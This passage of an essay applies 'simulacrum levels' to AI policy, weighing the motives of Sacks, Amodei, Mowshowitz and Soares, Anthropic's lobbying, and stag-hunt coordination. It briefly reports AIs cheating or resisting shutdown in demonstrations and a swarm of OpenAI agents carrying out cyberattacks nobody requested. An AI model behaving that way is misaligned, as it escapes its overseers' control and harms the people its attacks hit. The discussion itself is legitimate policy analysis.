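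The size of the danger is a separate factual question, and knowing who profits from the rules doesn't help to answer it. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told interviewers in September that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A burden on small developers wouldn't prove a bad motive, because safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

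Sacks had already challenged Amodei's motives in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. That question isn't a very good test of sincerity. In the summer post on the open letter, Mowshowitz compares a slowdown to a stag hunt, where everyone gains if all cooperate but anyone who cooperates alone does worse than if they hadn't tried. A company in that position could sincerely want a binding rule for everyone and still refuse to stop first.

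Anthropic has taken some small steps alone. VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Either a sincere company afraid of losing its lead or one that only wanted to look careful might start with something this small.

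VandeHei and Allen are inclined to believe the labs, because businesses normally fight limits on competition and the labs are asking for them. But asking for a limit is good evidence of sincerity only if the limit would hurt the company that asks, and Sacks thinks these limits would help the labs. Judging the labs' motives therefore requires first knowing whether the limits would hurt them.

Amodei's account of his strategy makes the motives even harder to separate. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract good staff and other companies adopt the same practices to compete, and he says this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. When someone accepts a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. The recruit is telling the truth, but Amodei wants them to say it for its effect on those companies.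 If safety and staying ahead call for the same conduct, nobody can tell from his conduct which he cares about more.

The timing of the essay doesn't show whether it is sincere either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, who are more open to regulating AI, will take control of Congress in January. Both a lobbyist and someone who honestly wanted the law to pass would choose that moment.

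The other side makes claims about motive too. Amodei has called equating regulation with capture a Silicon Valley shorthand, which suggests that people repeat it because others around them do. Mowshowitz goes further and accuses those who make the charge of wanting free models and public money. He complains that they talk of "regulatory capture" even when a proposal puts costs only on the leading companies. Some of them may have those motives, but the worry about capture isn't just a way to signal membership in Sacks's coalition. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but still doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

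The reversal test can help here, because Sacks has said what might change his mind. In October he conceded that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." If Congress took up a bill covering only the few largest developers and he dropped the charge of capture, that would be evidence for level 1. If he repeated the charge word for word, level 2 or 3 would look more likely, although he might have other honest objections to the bill. A similar test applies to Amodei. If he wants to hold back startups, he should lose interest in a law that firmly exempts them. Continued support would count in his favour, but it wouldn't rule out a wish to slow down rivals of Anthropic's own size.

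### Can anyone check a diagnosis?

In a review of Hoffman's 2020 post, the LessWrong user DirectedEvolution made the strongest objection to reading people this way. An analyst who assigns a level notes that a statement departs from the literal truth, then asserts a reason that nobody can verify. Doing this properly would require hard-to-get information about individual psychology and the inner workings of institutions. DirectedEvolution had rarely if ever found that such a diagnosis made the speaker's behaviour easier to predict, and wanted to see attempts to falsify the model or forecast something with it.

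DirectedEvolution offers haste as an alternative explanation for much bad argument. People who are under pressure, short of time and protecting their egos say whatever seems sensible at the time, much as players in a fast chess game make moves that a computer can easily refute. We learn little about chess by asking why a bad move appealed to the player. Cowen and Andreessen could have written their posts in the same way, without any theory of a dial in mind.

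Another reader agreed that nobody had made much of a case for the model's explanatory power, but thought it was wrong to give up on it. The reader argued that knowing what produces recurring kinds of nonsense helps people predict what will happen and avoid being fooled, and that Level 3 might sometimes be a useful way to coordinate. DirectedEvolution accepted that the levels refer to something real, but replied that the people using them tend to go straight from guesswork to claims about how to improve the world.

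The reply shows that a good theory of nonsense would be worth having, but not that the levels are a good one. In the AI cases, most of the predictions follow from simple facts about interests. For example, anyone who knows what Nvidia sells could have guessed which letter Huang would sign. One reader tried to apply the levels to Mowshowitz's statement that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "wants" to build chip factories costing up to seven trillion dollars. The reader pointed out that we know only what Altman says he wants, and couldn't tell which level Altman was speaking on. The reader then began to wonder about Mowshowitz's level too.

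The reversal test partly answers the objection, because an analyst only has to watch what a speaker says when conditions change. It works best when the analyst writes down the condition in advance, as with Sacks and a narrower bill. But in politics the facts, the audience and the allies often change together, and then the analyst can't tell which of them changed what the speaker says.

Another danger is that the diagnosis itself serves a coalition. Calling an opponent's argument level 3 tells one's own side that it needn't answer. Mowshowitz's label "vibers" and Sacks's label "doomers" both have this effect, whatever else they do. In a comment that Hoffman attached to his post, Zack M. Davis described people who stop believing in any reality beyond the social one. They hear "God doesn't exist" as a bid to take resources from the monotheists, and stop asking whether it is true. Someone who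 gets used to sorting arguments by level could start listening the same way.

Mowshowitz does not seem to diagnose only his enemies. He defended Anthropic against Sacks in 2025, but when the company's draft bill leaked, he called its terms bad and the situation "quite bad" in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In December, he criticised Amodei, with whom he often agrees, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He complained that Amodei "feels obligated" to open his essays with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things can turn out well. That complaint is close to a level 3 or 4 reading of Amodei.

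Correctly identifying a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Amodei could want to cripple his competitors and still be right that companies are losing control of their models, and Sacks could be protecting startup investors and still be right about fixed costs. Motive matters most when listeners have to take someone's word. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have good reason to ask what the employees stand to gain by saying so. They have much less reason to ask that about Sacks's argument on costs, which anyone can check against the text of a bill. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside the labs could check some of the companies' claims, so outsiders would have less need to guess at motives.

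## Should people concerned about AI speak only at level 1?

Advocates who don't want listeners guessing at their motives could try saying only what they believe. Mowshowitz gave similar advice in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. When Rob Wiblin asked him at the end what people should take away from the levels, he said they should "focus as much as possible on level 1" and talk with others who do the same. They should also notice when somebody isn't at level 1, and discount that person's statements as claims about what is true. If someone is listening for loyalty or mood, it may be best to avoid them, or at least to answer with that in mind. Earlier in the interview, he had said that a lot of rationality consists of rewarding people for speaking at level 1 and punishing or discouraging the rest. Punishing people is riskier than discounting their statements, because a wrong or partisan judgment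 about someone's level then leads to punishing them unfairly.

Mowshowitz says most ordinary talk is at levels 1 and 2, but anyone who isn't watching for danger on levels 3 and 4 is "a fool". For example, a researcher briefing a conservative senator can leave out a joke about the president without changing anything she says about AI. He thinks the best communicators work on all four levels at once, and gives the parables of Jesus and Buddha as examples.

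Wiblin was puzzled because he often says things to influence people but wouldn't say them if they were false. Mowshowitz answered that this combines levels 1 and 2 and describes the Sage, his character who says only true things that don't have bad consequences. A Sage who learns how a model could help someone make a pathogen can keep the method secret, but can't tell reporters that the model is harmless.

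But the Sage's rule doesn't settle the usual dilemma in AI policy. Suppose an adviser thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but talks to a senator only about terrorists making bioweapons, because she expects that mentioning the bigger worry would end the meeting. Everything she says is true, and she is withholding something she thinks it would do harm to say. But the senator will leave with the wrong idea of what worries her. In *AI #123* (July 2025), Mowshowitz asked for more than the Sage's rule does. He often emphasises mundane dangers himself, but thinks people who do so shouldn't hide that these aren't their real objection. They can say that they worry about superintelligence, and that AI will cause the smaller problem even if superintelligence never arrives.

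### The case for plain speech

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the adviser is making a serious mistake. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that many people who understand the dangers of AI are too cowardly about them, especially in Washington. He uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem in plain language. A person can do this politely, and can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree. Even people building superintelligence could do it by saying that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that they themselves are going ahead because they expect to do it better than the next person.

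Soares thinks listeners pick up on shame and treat a worry as shameful if the speaker does. He also thinks that talking about palatable dangers draws attention away from the main one and makes people suspicious. He describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

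His other evidence is the response to the book, which doesn't soften its message. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. This shows that some serious people will put their names to a blunt warning, but not that bluntness worked better than caution. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group, and a retired official risks less by endorsing a book than a politician does by casting a vote. At the time of the essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly.

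Soares applies the argument to SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong and that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a benefit to established firms. He asks why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really thought everyone might die.

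Soares admits that the veto fits both views. In the comments he added that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Mowshowitz, who thinks more highly of the bill, thinks that openly giving the real reasons, even in the bill's text, would have improved its chances, but that tougher requirements wouldn't have. Opponents attacked it as a "doomer" bill anyway, so its supporters were hurt by the association with extinction without getting to explain it. That is a good criticism of the messaging, but Soares's objection that the remedy doesn't fit the danger would still apply to a bill that warned of extinction and asked for annual reports.

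Some readers doubted that timid speech is common. One commenter knew people who had worked on SB 1047 and thought they were quite willing to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. Soares replied that even their talk of mitigating "extreme risks" was timid, comparing it to bringing up gravity risks in a car heading for a cliff. They disagreed partly about what counts as timid, and neither gave data on how common it is.

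The same commenter thought policymakers had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that demonstrations of AIs cheating or resisting shutdown had mattered at least as much as new capabilities. He also credited the people who had spent years showing Congress such evidence. His 2023 reception is weak evidence against the commenter's view, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out by then.

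People who speak plainly also won't all say the same thing. One commenter, who put the chance of disaster nearer 25% than 90%, couldn't honestly just say that AI development should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but didn't foresee what would replace it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with Soares on much, suggested that people find the position they have courage in and state that without embarrassment. This is the better advice, because people who repeat Soares's conclusion to show their bravery would be at level 3.

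### Anthropic's careful line

In his 2025 reply to Sacks, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's restraint over the years a deliberate insider strategy. The company avoided antagonising anyone, played down the risk of extinction in public and gave only measured support to regulation, while Amodei stressed the need to beat China. It asked for and got major changes that weakened SB 1047, but still didn't endorse the bill.

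The case for this approach is that a modest law is better than a strong bill that fails. One defender of Anthropic on LessWrong said the company had been trying to turn a bill that couldn't pass into one that could. The veto doesn't support that defence, but later laws do. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported, all of which make AI companies disclose more about safety. Soares's essay doesn't cite a comparable law that came from blunter speech.

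Critics thought this caution left nobody at the company making the case for what was actually necessary. Many of them concluded that Anthropic had sold out, since caution was also good for its business. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had even been playing down existential risk in ways he knew they didn't believe. The Sage's rule forbids this if they made false statements, but he didn't quote any. Sacks and his co-hosts attacked Anthropic despite its caution, but only after the company had lobbied against the administration's plans, so caution may have protected it until then.

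In his June essay, Amodei gives two reasons for having asked only for modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. One is that most policymakers saw AI as just another consumer technology, so these measures "felt like all that was possible", although they weren't enough. The other is that nobody knew what form the risks would take, so stricter laws might well have missed them. Anthropic was holding back if its reason was political, but if its reason was uncertainty, it was saying what it thought and its critics simply disagreed. Both reasons may have applied, but outsiders had no good way to tell. Anthropic could have met most of Soares's standard by adding one sentence at the time to say that it didn't think these laws were enough.

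Anthropic became much more direct in 2026. In January its CEO, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word warning about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down in making AI more capable. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because AI was increasingly building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. We would expect someone speaking at level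 1 to change their claims in response to events like these.

Amodei's directness didn't make everyone trust him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine but still didn't want the industry to police itself.

In October, *Politico* published the draft bill that Sacks criticised, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates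 their ideal bill, but objected that lawmakers still learn from a draft what its author is asking for, so it becomes the starting point for bargaining. If a company is known for asking for less than it wants, it is also hard to know whether a weak bill is a tactic or its real preference.

Amodei answered his critics in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report. He defended the earlier strategy as an attempt to get the strictest politically realistic rules. But he conceded that Anthropic shouldn't have made the draft look like a complete bill, and that its clauses overriding state laws were too broad. He promised that the company would support what it had said it would, and that this would soon be clear.

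### Do level 1 speakers lose?

The commenter who praised Jobs, Disney and Musk under Mowshowitz's August 2020 post thought that a group devoted to level 1 would lose. Its members might learn to resist manipulation at level 2, but skilled players of levels 3 and 4 could destroy the group from outside before it became powerful. If the group tried to copy these players' methods, it would still lose, because the methods come naturally to the players. The commenter therefore thought that such a group needs a level 4 player on its side.

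Mowshowitz replied that there are three mistakes to avoid. People can shun levels 3 and 4 as dark arts and so become ineffective. They can fail to grasp how alien those levels are. Or they can get so absorbed in those levels that they lose touch with reality.

The commenter is probably right that true statements don't win political fights on their own. But relying on a level 4 ally is risky. If Strawperson was right that people at level 4 want above all to be on the winning side, this ally will leave as soon as the group starts losing, when it most needs help.

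It seems safer to keep the content at level 1 and think about the other levels when choosing who delivers it, and where. How an audience will hear something is a factual question. Soares, for example, asked his friend from SB 1047 which of the book's endorsements would most impress people in Washington. The endorsements are sincere, and a senator who cares about defence will find it easier to agree with a national security expert than with a Berkeley researcher. Mowshowitz also accepts some division of labour. He hasn't joined Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to development, but he told 80,000 Hours that someone should sometimes be out picketing if that is what they believe.

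### Group signals and the stag hunt

Hoffman thought that some level 3 communication is healthy, and a LessWrong user has given an argument for why it might even be necessary. *Simulacrum 3 As Stag-Hunt Strategy* (johnswentworth, 2021) starts from the stag hunt, the puzzle that Mowshowitz applied to an AI slowdown. A rabbit hunter always gets a small reward, while a stag hunter gets a large one if everyone else hunts stag too, and otherwise nothing. With two hunters and some invented numbers, your payoffs might be:

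| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 5 | 0 |
| You hunt rabbit | 2 | 2 |

Hunting stag is worth it only if you think the other hunter is more than 40% likely to join you, since 40% of 5 is 2. The confidence you need in each hunter rises with the size of the group, and with ten hunters deciding independently, you would need to be just over 90% sure of each of the other nine. So everyone may settle for rabbit even though they would all prefer stag.

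Suppose someone announces that stag is the better choice whatever anyone else does. The table shows that this is false, and nobody is fooled. But everyone would gain if they all acted on it, so they pretend to be convinced. Each hunter sees the others agreeing and becomes more confident that they will turn up, and then stag is the better choice. The speaker doesn't need to try to fool anyone, only to appear to try, which is the "pretending to pretend" of level 3.

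The essay's real-world example is a chart in T-Mobile's 2016 annual report that shows growth accelerating, although the numbers printed on it rise in almost a straight line. Serious investors have their own spreadsheets, so johnswentworth guesses that the chart wasn't meant to fool them. In this explanation, a phone network becomes more valuable as it grows, so each investor wants to invest if enough others do, and they all play along with the chart. But the designer may simply have wanted the chart to look exciting.

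The hunters could coordinate without the false claim. They change their minds because they learn what the others will do, and "I'll hunt stag if you will" could tell them that truthfully. With these payoffs, someone who plans to hunt rabbit gains nothing by lying about it. The false claim also hurts anyone naive enough to believe it, since they may hunt stag alone and come back with nothing. One reviewer hoped that people could eventually coordinate without falsehoods, but didn't know how to do it reliably at scale. A commenter noted that a stickler for literal truth could wreck the hunt by pointing out that stag isn't always best.

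AI companies have a harder problem, because a company that keeps racing while its rival slows down gets ahead. Suppose the payoff for hunting rabbit while the other player hunts stag is 4 instead of 2. Hunting stag is then worthwhile only if you are at least two-thirds sure the other player will too, and that player has a reason to promise cooperation and then break the promise. If the payoff is 6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and neither slogans nor sincere pledges will help unless breaking a pledge carries a penalty. The evaluators Amodei wants could catch broken promises but wouldn't by themselves penalize them.

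The members of Congress who privately praised Soares's book are probably closer to the original table. A member who speaks alone about extinction may look strange, while one who keeps quiet is safe, but if enough of them spoke together, they could all say what they think. They can do this without saying anything false, but they need to know how many of their colleagues agree, which a joint public letter would show them. Soares's request that supporters pre-order the book to get it onto the best-seller lists works similarly. Buying a copy early shows which side you are on, and the list lets everyone else see how many people have done it.
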